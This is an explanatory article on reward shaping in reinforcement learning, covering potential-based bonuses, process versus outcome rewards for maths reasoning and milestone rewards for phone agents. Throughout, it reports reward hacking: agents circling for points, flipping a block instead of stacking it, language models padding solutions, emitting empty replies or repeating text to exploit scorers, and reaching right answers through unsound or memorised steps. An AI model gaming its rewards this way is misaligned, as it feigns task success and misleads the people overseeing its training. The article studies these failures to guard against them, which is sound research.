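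A potential-based bonus works like a loan. The agent receives it early, pays interest for as long as it holds it, and repays it in full at the end. The agent keeps an ordinary milestone bonus even if the rest of the attempt goes badly.

The repayment is easy to leave out by mistake. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible end states. One has an outcome reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has an outcome reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent chooses between them from a state with a potential of zero. At a discount factor of 0.99, the bonuses make the first end state worth 990 and the second only 109.9, so the agent maximizes its total reward by choosing the one with no outcome reward. The bonuses favor the wrong end state at any discount factor above about 0.1.

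This doesn't contradict the telescoping sum, because the end states contribute different values of γⁿΦ(sₙ). Grześ fixes the problem by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The last step then subtracts whatever the agent has built up. Cancelling only the last bonus would not be enough, because the agent might already have collected a large one for approaching the wrong end state.

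The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short, as happens in most training. Any state can then be the last, but Grześ points out that a state may keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem concerns the best policy, so it doesn't guarantee how quickly training will find one. A perfect potential would make learning almost trivial, but a designer who knew it would already have solved the task. In the row of four positions, the best achievable returns from each position are 97, 98, 99 and 100. With these as the potentials, every step to the right scores 0 and every step to the left scores −2, so the agent can immediately tell a good move from a bad one.

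Parr warns that a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration on the wrong states, though the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) examines algorithms that keep a running estimate of each action's value. It shows that a learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential added to its estimates. The bonuses therefore help or hurt learning as much as good or bad starting estimates would.

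This may be one reason why the theorem has had more influence on textbooks than on robotics. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the theorem's guarantee. Several studies have reported faster learning with potentials, but mostly in grid worlds and other small problems.

A more serious limit of the theorem is that if the designer's original outcome reward favours the wrong behaviour, the best policy will still be wrong whatever potential is added.

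### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, the game doesn't directly award points for progress around the course, only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the points as the reward because it assumed that a high score would reflect racing well.

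The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. OpenAI adds that no boat could have scored as much by completing the course normally, so circling was a better strategy than racing under the reward the agent had.

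Like the bicycle agent, the boat agent collected rewards repeatedly by circling. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to shaping that was not potential-based. That explanation fits if finishing the race is the outcome reward and the targets are a bonus, but the agent had no separate reward for finishing. If OpenAI had kept the game's score and added a potential-based bonus, circling would still have been the best policy, by the theorem.

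A fix based on Ng and colleagues' method would need a new outcome reward, for finishing the race, with the boat's position along the course as the potential. Counting each target only once would be simpler and would stop the circling, but it would still reward detours to collect targets. OpenAI proposed moving away from hand-written rewards, for example by having the agent imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. It also suggested that a very small amount of human feedback on the agent's performance might have been enough.

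### A block turned upside down

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm had six joints and a three-fingered gripper, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 simulated seconds. To succeed, the arm had to reach the brick, grasp it, lift it and line it up precisely with the other one, and a clumsy grasp could ruin the stacking later.

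Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one. One version of the reward was based on the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which was much easier than stacking it. This put the block's bottom face one block's height above the table, about where it would be if the block were sitting on the blue one.

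This is substitute satisfaction. Rewarding the agent only once would not have prevented it, but a better description of the result might have. Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the top face to be above the bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. They add that a designer can easily miss one such condition, and that a stronger learning algorithm is more likely to find the gap.

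The designers could also have kept a reward for a completed stack and used the height only as a potential. The agent would then have gained reward for flipping the block but lost it when the episode ended without a stack. Flipping could still have distracted the agent during training, but it would not have been the best policy.

Popov and colleagues also reduced the need for milestone rewards by starting some attempts from states along a successful run, such as with the brick already in the gripper. The agent could then practise the last part of the task and receive the outcome reward without first mastering the earlier parts. With these starting states, it learned the full task in about 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 robots, compared with up to 10 million steps without them, even with shaping rewards. The approach depends on having a successful run to take the states from.

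They also updated the networks more often so that the agent learned more from each attempt. On the separate tasks of grasping a brick and stacking one already in the gripper, they rewarded the agent only for success. With one update per step, it had made no apparent progress on stacking after a million steps, but with 40 it learned its first successful stacking policies after about 200,000. An outcome reward that seems too rare to learn from may therefore be enough for a more efficient algorithm.

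### Keys that nobody rewarded

In the bicycle, boat and block examples, the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. Langosco, Koch and colleagues found in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that an agent can learn to pursue a milestone for its own sake even when the designer rewards only the outcome.

The agent moved through randomly generated mazes that contained keys and chests. Opening a chest required a key and used it up. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened and nothing for picking up keys. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key it could find did well.

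Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted return. Sometimes it even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if pursuing an objective other than the one its designers rewarded. They accept that another objective might explain the same behaviour, so it would be too strong to say the agent "wants" keys. But they expect agents to pick up such proxies quite often, since an intermediate goal tends to come up more frequently than the final one and may be easier to learn.

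The training mazes did very little to correct the habit. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of task with either 3 keys and 10 chests or 10 keys and 3 chests. With 3 keys, an agent that values keys for their own sake picks them up rather early but still opens chests, so it scores almost as well as an agent that values only chests. With 10 keys, it makes long detours and scores noticeably worse.

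Variety in training can help. In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run there. When they later moved the coin, the agent largely ignored it. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

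No potential would have solved this, because the reward for opening chests was already correct. The theorem concerns the best policy for the task the designer specified, but the agent's training did not determine what it would do in mazes unlike those it had seen.

### Shaping rewards written by language models

Designers increasingly ask language models to write the bonuses they once wrote themselves. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), Wang, Tang and colleagues gave a model a description of a task and had it write the reward function as a short program, which they then used to train a small agent, usually in a simple grid world. Most of the functions came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

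The first drafts had two recurring faults. In *reward flooding*, bonuses pile up until the agent can score well without finishing the task, as happened with the bicycle. In the other, the model misinterpreted the simulator's information, so the bonus did not correspond to the event it was meant to reward.

Whether the bonuses helped depended heavily on how often the agent could succeed without them. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. It succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with only the outcome reward and 97.6 per cent with a revised set of bonuses. On a smaller grid, the agent succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time without bonuses, and the model's first draft of the bonuses lowered this to 85.3 per cent.

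In a task that involved crossing a strip of lava, the first draft of the bonuses reduced the agent's success rate from 64 to 38 per cent. Revising them raised it only to 54 per cent, and even bonuses that people had designed and tuned did no better than no bonuses. A bonus has less to add when the agent already reaches the outcome fairly often, and it can still mislead the agent.

Wang and colleagues tested the drafts in a short trial, comparing the agent's shaped reward with its actual success rate. If the average reward was above 0.5 but fewer than 20 per cent of attempts succeeded, they warned the model that the agent might be collecting bonuses without finishing. The model then rewrote the reward function, up to three times. The check was rough and sometimes raised false alarms, but it would have flagged the boat immediately if someone had recorded whether the boat finished.

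Much of the improvement seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes in advance. Wang and colleagues included the same warnings in the first request, then compared a single draft with repeated revision for three language models on two tasks. None of the six differences was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Generating several reward functions and keeping the best was also competitive.

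On the larger key-and-door grid, success depended far more on which reward function the model wrote than on luck in training. Success rates had a standard deviation of 47.5 percentage points across reward functions and 0.3 points across repeated training with the same function. A designer who tests one reward function therefore learns little about the next one the model will write.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these bonuses carry no guarantee, because nothing requires them to take the potential-based form. Another approach is to have the model judge only how promising each state is, then calculate the bonus from those judgements. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) give a small model pairs of images from a simulated robot task and ask which image is closer to the goal. They train a second network to turn these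 preferences into a potential.

Small models make more mistakes, but when their judgements are used as a potential, a mistake can slow learning without changing the best policy. Müller and Kudenko can therefore use smaller models than they could if the judgements were the reward itself. They report faster learning on simulated robot tasks such as opening a drawer, and larger gains when the judgements were more accurate.

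They follow Grześ in setting the potential to zero at the end of each episode, and they cap it at 0.9, just below the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Without the cap, a state just before the goal might have a potential of 3, and the step that reaches the goal would then score 1 − 3 = −2. The theorem would still hold over the whole episode, but a learner that had only just discovered the goal would receive a negative reward for reaching it. With the cap, that step always scores at least 0.1.

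Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, let a language model choose the milestones as well. The model breaks a task into subgoals, such as finding a key and then opening a door, and scores the agent's progress towards the current subgoal from 0 to 1. In a trial on 20 grid-world tasks, a model's plans included only 55 per cent of the correct subgoals on average, so a guarantee that holds even when the model's feedback is poor would be valuable.

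Hounwanou and colleagues argue that their bonus provides one. Writing g for the current subgoal, they define it as

F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

They tested it on a task with three states, where even potentials up to 20 times the size of the original reward left the best policy unchanged. But the subgoal never changed in that test, and the sum telescopes only while g stays the same. If the agent picks up the key and its score for "find the key" reaches 1, the next bonus starts from its score for "open the door", which may be 0. Later bonuses never subtract the 1, so the agent has in effect received an ordinary milestone bonus.

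The method also lets the language model revise its plan during an episode. An agent whose subgoal was to open the door might therefore drop the key and lose nothing, because its score for the door was already 0. It could then wait until a new plan made finding the key its subgoal, and collect the bonus again. Hounwanou and colleagues do not report this happening, but their formula allows it.

Scoring the new state against the new subgoal, g′, fixes this. The bonus becomes γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), and the terms cancel. On its own, this change would penalise the agent for finishing a subgoal, because its score would fall from 1 to 0 when the next subgoal began. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the potential, as Ng and colleagues did with their flags, removes that penalty. The count would have to go down again if the agent dropped the key.

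## Rewarding steps or answers in mathematical reasoning

In a grid world, the simulator registers exactly when the agent picks up a key. A language model solving a maths problem produces only text, and deciding whether a given line is progress takes some judgement. A developer can avoid making that judgement by rewarding only the final answer, which a program can compare with the known correct answer.

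Suppose a model must find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. With x as the numerator, a correct solution starts from 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands this to 5x = 6x − 14 and finds x = 14. If the model instead expands the bracket to 6x − 7, it answers 7. An outcome reward gives the whole attempt zero, including the lines that set up the equation correctly. Process rewards could give 1 for each line before the mistake and 0 for the mistaken line and every line after it.

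Rewards for individual steps usually come from a *process reward model*, a network trained to score steps. Developers train a language model on problems with partial solutions to predict, after each step, whether the work so far is correct. The probability it assigns to "correct" is the step's score. An *outcome reward model* differs only in its training labels, which record whether the final answer was right.

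Developers can use these scores to pick the highest-rated of many solutions a model writes to a problem, or as rewards in training. Training requires a much more reliable scorer, because it also reinforces whatever the scorer rates highly by mistake.

### DeepMind's comparison of 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured the *final-answer error*, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and the *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains a wrong step. Human raters estimated the trace error from 200 solutions per model.

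To build the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the model could no longer reach the right solution without undoing it. Every step before the mistake was labeled "correct" and every step from the mistake onward "incorrect", which gave 9,856 labels.

At test time, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and some method then selected one.

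| How the model learned | How it selected a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

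Rewarding answers produced nearly as many right answers as imitating full human solutions, and the people preparing the data only had to supply the final number. But more of those right answers came with wrong steps. The trace error rates are rough estimates because raters often disagreed. The 12.4 per cent figure would be 2.1 per cent if a step counted as wrong only when both raters objected, and 22.8 per cent if one objection were enough.

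Uesato and colleagues also found that the outcome reward model's scores agreed with the human labels for steps 85 per cent of the time, but with the answer labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer. Training the policy on this model's scores, instead of directly on right answers, cut the trace error from 12.4 to 5.5 per cent. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where bad reasoning usually leads to a wrong answer.

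### 800,000 labelled steps

Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection of competition questions. People labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant valid but misleading or unhelpful. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

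Labelling solutions with obvious errors does little to improve a process reward model, so Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each. In smaller experiments, a label on a solution selected this way was about as useful as 2.6 ordinary labels.

The process reward model scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. If those probabilities are right, the score is the chance that every step is correct. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. An outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the process reward model got 72.9 per cent right, compared with 63.8 per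 cent for the outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for the most common answer.

The two large reward models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and used the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels still gave clearly better results. However, they never used the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment shows that step scores are good for choosing among solutions, but not whether they are safe as rewards.

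Later work was less encouraging about rewarding steps. Human labels are expensive, so researchers began to label steps automatically, by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counting the right answers. According to Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, rewards from models trained on these labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1 to 2 per cent. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that process reward models, which score each step, typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests that the statistical advantage of step labels may be less fundamental than people had thought.

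### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

DeepSeek tried a process reward model and dropped it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company instead trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards based on simple rules. For one reward, a program compared the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or ran its code against a set of tests. A second reward depended only on whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

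For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the training algorithm compared each solution's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 are right, each right solution gets an A of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm makes every word of a solution more or less likely according to that single number. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Its solutions grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although neither habit was directly rewarded.

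DeepSeek says it abandoned step scores partly because a single step in general reasoning is hard to define and its correctness is hard to judge. Models did not label steps well enough, and people could not label enough of them. DeepSeek's most serious objection is that a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it to counter this takes more computing power and complicates the rest of training.

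This objection applies to any learned scorer, whether it scores steps or answers. DeepSeek also refused to use a neural network to score answers to reasoning problems. It used such networks to reward helpfulness and safety, which no rule could score, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek accepts that process reward models work well for choosing among finished solutions, and that its own failure with them does not prove that the approach cannot work.

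Rewarding only answers also had drawbacks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, as one might expect when readability isn't rewarded. For the next model, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance.

The more basic drawback of rewarding only answers is that training stalls when every attempt at a problem fails. If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, all the attempts fail in 85 per cent of groups of 16. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that a small model with 7 billion parameters failed every attempt on 41.7 per cent of the problems in MATH and 79.2 per cent of those in a harder set. After a full pass through the training problems, the figures were still 39.3 and 77.5 per cent. Step scores could help with these problems if developers could keep the model from learning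 to exploit the scores.

### Adding up the scores or taking the worst

The effect of rewarding steps depends heavily on how their scores are combined into a reward for the whole solution. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards. Suppose a solution has three steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, where the last contains a mistake, and the scorer also gives 0.9 to an empty step such as "Let us think about this carefully." Adding that empty step would raise the total from 1.9 to 2.8 without correcting the mistake.

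| Solution | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps scored 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus five empty steps | 6.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The same three steps with the mistake corrected | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| One empty step and nothing else | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, the model gains far more by padding the solution than by correcting it. It collects reward repeatedly, like the boat that kept hitting the same targets. Padding does not change the minimum score, which rises only when the model repairs the worst step.

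Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, proposed training on the minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return, and the steps after it receive nothing. To implement this without changing the training code, they multiply each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores:

r* = r × exp(−r/T) / Σ exp(−r/T)

With T = 0.1, the value they used, the scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999. These add up to roughly 0.1, so ordinary summing now behaves like taking the minimum.

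The scorer, trained on PRM800K, tended to give high scores to opening lines that planned the solution and lower scores to the calculations that followed. When the model was rewarded for the sum of these scores, it learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed after 25 training steps, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30 across five tests, down from 39.5 before training. When the model was rewarded for the minimum score instead, it averaged 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 it reached with rewards for right answers, and it learned about three times as fast as it did with those rewards.

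But the last row of the table shows a weakness that taking the minimum doesn't fix. A solution with only one step has no other steps that could lower its score. At around training step 270, the model began to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and its step rewards rose while its right answers disappeared. The scorer processes text from left to right, so it scores a harmless opening without any sign that no solution will follow. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same collapse into empty or nonsensical replies with a scorer trained on human labels. With a scorer trained without such labels, the hacking came later, and the model instead wrote one step and stopped.

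Cheng and colleagues gave the training program the correct answers to about 800 of its 8,000 problems and added a reward for matching them. Training then remained stable, and the average score rose to 53.3. Nearly all of that improvement came from one small test, on which accuracy rose from 60 to 82.5 per cent. Without that test, the averages for answer rewards, step rewards and the mixture of the two are all between 45 and 46. But the mixture also did best on two other models, by 2 to 3 points, and its stability may matter more than the extra points. The published scores come from the best version of each model saved during training, so they exclude the damage done after hacking began.

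### Rewarding the change in the chance of success

Another way to make empty steps worthless is to score each step by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching the right answer. Setlur and colleagues write Q for the chance of success after a given step and reward the difference:

progress = Q after the step − Q before it

Their experiments show why the difference is needed. When they rewarded the level of Q, as estimated with a strong model, the policy learned only to rephrase the question. Each rephrasing scored highly because a strong model can solve the problem just as well from a rephrased question. It would score zero if the reward measured progress.

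Setlur and colleagues' progress reward resembles the potential-based bonuses of Ng and colleagues, which also reward differences. But it credits each step only with its own change, so the 1999 guarantee for those bonuses doesn't apply. Setlur and colleagues also keep a reward for the right answer.

The chance of success depends on which policy finishes the solution. If the policy being trained finishes it, the progress reward adds nothing, because the standard algorithm already accounts for the change in that chance. Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate *prover* policy. If the prover is so weak that it always fails or so strong that it always succeeds, its results don't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

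One simple prover runs the original policy K times and succeeds if any attempt is correct. If the policy succeeds with probability p, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Suppose the policy has a 5 per cent chance of success after a poor step and a 20 per cent chance after a good one.

| Attempts allowed | Success after the poor step | Success after the good step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
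| 1 | 5% | 20% | 15 points |
| 4 | 19% | 59% | 40 points |
| 32 | 81% | 99.9% | 19 points |
| 100 | 99.4% | Almost 100% | Under 1 point |

In tests of searching for solutions, four attempts usually worked best. In training, Google's Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters became over 7 per cent more accurate with progress rewards than with answer rewards alone, and the smaller model needed about a sixth as many samples. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice even for the larger policy.

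Running the prover from every step would be slow, so Setlur and colleagues train a network to predict its progress. The policy could still exploit the network's errors, and experiments with small models on MATH are a fairly weak test of whether it would.

### Step scores as a last resort

VeriGate, by Agrawal and colleagues, limits the damage by ignoring step scores most of the time. The model writes a group of solutions, and a program checks their answers. If some are right and some wrong, training uses only the answers, as DeepSeek did. If all are right, the step scores are still ignored. If all are wrong, VeriGate uses a process reward model to score the steps, and each step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later ones, compared with the group average.

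This reintroduces the sum and the risk of padding. Suppose a group contains only the first two solutions from the earlier table, both wrong. The short solution's steps have credits of 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1. The padded solution's credits start at 6.4, 5.5 and 4.6 and fall to 0.9. The average credit across all steps is 3.0, so training discourages every step of the short solution and encourages the first five steps of the padded one, including the mistake.

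Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising or rescaling all the credits in a group together does not affect training, but padding a single solution changes the credits unevenly. In their experiments, VeriGate produced far fewer wrong solutions with high step scores than a method that used step scores alone. But they measured this by multiplying the scores, and padding lowers the product, so the measure could have missed padded solutions. The gate itself is probably the better protection, because step scores stop influencing a problem once one attempt succeeds.

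The gate did make a large difference to the smaller of the two models, which has 1.5 billion parameters. That model solved 41.6 per cent of a 500-problem MATH test after training with VeriGate, compared with 34.0 per cent after the same training without the gate. It solved 39.8 per cent after training on answers alone and 14.2 per cent after training on multiplied step scores alone.

The paper's headline gains over answer rewards are 20 per cent for the small model and 12 per cent for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures are averages of relative improvements on six tests. In percentage points, the average gains are about 3.0 and 1.6. On the AIME, for example, the larger model went from solving two problems out of 30 to solving three, a relative improvement of 50 per cent.

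### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answer rewards fail in the opposite way, by reinforcing bad reasoning that happens to produce the right answer. In one problem from Uesato and colleagues' study, a man changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly calculated that he uses six a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two and got the right answer, 12. Rewarding the answer reinforces that false statement along with the correct steps.

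A correct answer is enough for someone who needs only the number of masks. But a teacher wants an explanation that a pupil can follow, and a developer wants a model that can solve new problems whose answers nobody knows. For them, the answer is a proxy for sound reasoning. It is an awkward proxy because a program can discard solutions with wrong answers, but somebody has to read the remaining solutions to find those with bad reasoning.

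Luck alone can produce many of these. Let s be the share of attempts that reason soundly and reach the right answer, and g the chance that any other attempt lands on the right answer anyway. The unsound share of all right answers is then

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g)

| Attempts that reason soundly | Unsound share, five possible answers | Unsound share, 1,000 possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 0.1% |
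| 10% | 64% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 95% | 9% |

These figures assume that an unsound attempt picks an answer at random. Lucky guesses make up the largest share of right answers on the hardest problems, which are also where DeepSeek's formula gives each right answer the most weight. If one solution in 16 is right, its A is +3.87, compared with +1.73 when four are right. Multiple-choice questions are therefore risky for training a weak model, while AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, are much safer.

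However, a large range of possible answers doesn't prevent a model from recalling the correct one from memory. Researchers who read models' solutions closely have found what they call *miracle steps*, where a solution jumps to the correct result without support from the earlier steps. Their experiments suggest that the model has often recalled the answer, for instance from its original training text, independently of its written reasoning. They found enough of these and similar cases to conclude that checking only answers substantially overstates how well models reason.

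The same researchers trained a reward model to judge each whole solution against a rubric for that problem and to penalise gaps in the logic. Training with this model reduced miracle steps by 71 per cent compared with rewarding answers alone. The share of AIME problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts was both right and sound rose from 26.7 to 62.6 per cent. However, the rubric scorer is another learned network, so DeepSeek's worry applies to it too.

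Progress rewards have the same problem. Setlur and colleagues count a step as progress if it raises the chance of a right answer, even if the model would reach that answer by luck or memory.

Cheng and colleagues saw a more sudden version of the failure. In one run, the model produced a few long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker marked as correct, and training collapsed within five steps. The researchers then used a program to detect repeated text and gave those solutions no reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

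It is less clear how much answer rewards worsen reasoning in general. When Uesato and colleagues added them to a model that had been trained to imitate human solutions, wrong answers fell from 22.3 to 20.2 per cent. Trace errors rose from 11.4 to 12.1 per cent, but that change was well within the noise. They also think outcome rewards look better in maths than they would in some other domains. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, whereas manipulating a customer may well lead to a higher satisfaction rating.

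### Checking every step exactly

In a formal proof, a program can check the steps as reliably as the answer. A *proof checker* accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. For example, to prove that A implies (B implies A), one assumes A, assumes B, restates A from the first assumption, concludes that B implies A, and then concludes the full statement. People or models write such proofs in programming languages such as Lean, the best known among mathematicians. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts process reward models, which predict whether a step is right and can be gamed, with programmatic checks, which establish whether it is right.

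A valid step may still be useless. A policy rewarded for every valid line could write "1 = 1" forever, so the padding problem remains even with a perfect scorer. It is safer to reward a complete proof of the stated theorem. Such a proof contains no invalid steps, so a policy can't earn the reward through an unjustified step or two errors that cancel out.

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label individual steps, then trains a process reward model on those labels to score proofs in ordinary language. The labels are better grounded than those generated by another model and cost less than paying experts to write them. But the reward model is still learned, so a policy could exploit it if developers used its scores as a reward.

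Even with exact checking, the theorem in the file may not be the one its author meant. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many primes p have another prime at p + 2. Formally, for every number n there is a prime p greater than n such that p + 2 is also prime. If the author forgets to write "greater than n", the primes 3 and 5 prove the statement for every n, and Lean accepts the proof. This is substitute satisfaction, and checking the steps would not reveal it.

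## Milestone rewards for agents that operate apps and websites

An agent that operates a phone looks at a screenshot, chooses to tap, swipe or type, and then receives a new screenshot. To add a contact, it might have to open the right app, press a plus button, type a name and number into the right boxes, and save. AndroidWorld tests such agents on 116 tasks in 20 real apps. At the end of each task, a program checks whether the agent completed it.

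That check makes a sound outcome reward, but an untrained agent may rarely earn it. Suppose a task takes 30 taps, and the agent gets each one right 90 per cent of the time but can't recover from a mistake. It will finish the task in about 4 per cent of its attempts. In a set of eight attempts, all will fail 71 per cent of the time, and training will stall as it does on hard maths problems. Real agents can often press "back" and try again, so their odds are better.

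A developer could instead have a judge model score every tap, as process rewards score each step of a maths solution. The judge may give good scores to taps that work but don't advance the task. *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) proposes ADMIRE, a method that rewards the agent for reaching milestones.

### How ADMIRE finds and rewards milestones

The agent makes eight attempts at each task. When one succeeds, the language model GPT-4o reads the record of that attempt and lists the essential steps. For the task of adding a contact, the list might be "open the contacts app", "press the add button", "enter the name and number" and "save". GPT-4o replaces specific names and numbers with placeholders so that the list also fits other versions of the task.

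When a later attempt succeeds, GPT-4o compares it with the task's list of milestones and changes the list only if the new attempt took a better route, such as using a search bar instead of scrolling. A task has no milestones until the agent has completed it at least once. After 100 rounds of training, 84 per cent of the tasks had milestones, and by the end 93 per cent did.

A small network called Sentence-BERT detects milestones by measuring how similar a written description of the agent's action is to the milestone's text. A similarity above 0.75 counts as a match. The program compares each action only with the next milestone, so the agent can't skip ahead.

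Each step earns the reward below, where K is the number of milestones, k is the number reached so far, s is the similarity of a match and λ is the weight on milestones.

| | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Step that reaches a milestone | 1 + λs | λ(k/K + 0.5s) |
| Any other step | 1 | λk/K |

The weight λ starts at about 0.3 and shrinks by 1 per cent each round, so the outcome gradually matters more. An incorrectly formatted action also reduces the reward by 0.5.

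ADMIRE treats the two kinds of attempt differently because they have different problems. A successful attempt usually includes some useless taps, so the extra reward singles out the essential ones. A failed attempt would otherwise earn nothing, so ADMIRE rewards the progress it made. (VeriGate made a similar choice in maths, using step scores only when every answer was wrong.)

The training algorithm then applies DeepSeek's formula to single steps, comparing each step's reward with those of all the steps in the eight attempts.

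### Results on AndroidWorld

Zheng and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They also tested the models on MobileMiniWoB++, a set of 92 short web tasks that they did not use for training. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| | AndroidWorld, 7B | Hard AndroidWorld tasks, 7B | AndroidWorld, 3B | MobileMiniWoB++, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
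| Base model | 32.8 | 14.3 | 18.1 | 57.6 |
| Outcome reward | 39.7 | 9.5 | 26.7 | 51.1 |
| Process reward | 36.2 | 14.3 | 27.5 | 58.8 |
| ADMIRE | 44.0 | 19.0 | 31.0 | 61.1 |

The percentages for hard tasks correspond to 3 tasks out of 21 for the base model, 2 for the model trained on outcome rewards and 4 for the one trained with ADMIRE, so the apparent harm from outcome rewards and benefit from ADMIRE could easily be chance. The published breakdown by difficulty also implies that the model trained on outcome rewards completed 42 of all 116 tasks, or 36.2 per cent, which doesn't match its overall figure of 39.7 per cent.

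The better evidence for ADMIRE is that it did consistently well, beating both alternatives with both models on both tests. It also had the highest overall success rate in a text-based household game and a simulated online shop, with each of three training algorithms.

### Three milestones, then nothing

Suppose an agent attempting a task with four milestones reaches the first three at steps 2, 4 and 6, then chooses "wait" until the 20-step limit. In the published pseudocode, k is a running count that never falls, so each of the 14 idle steps earns 0.3 × 3/4 = 0.225.

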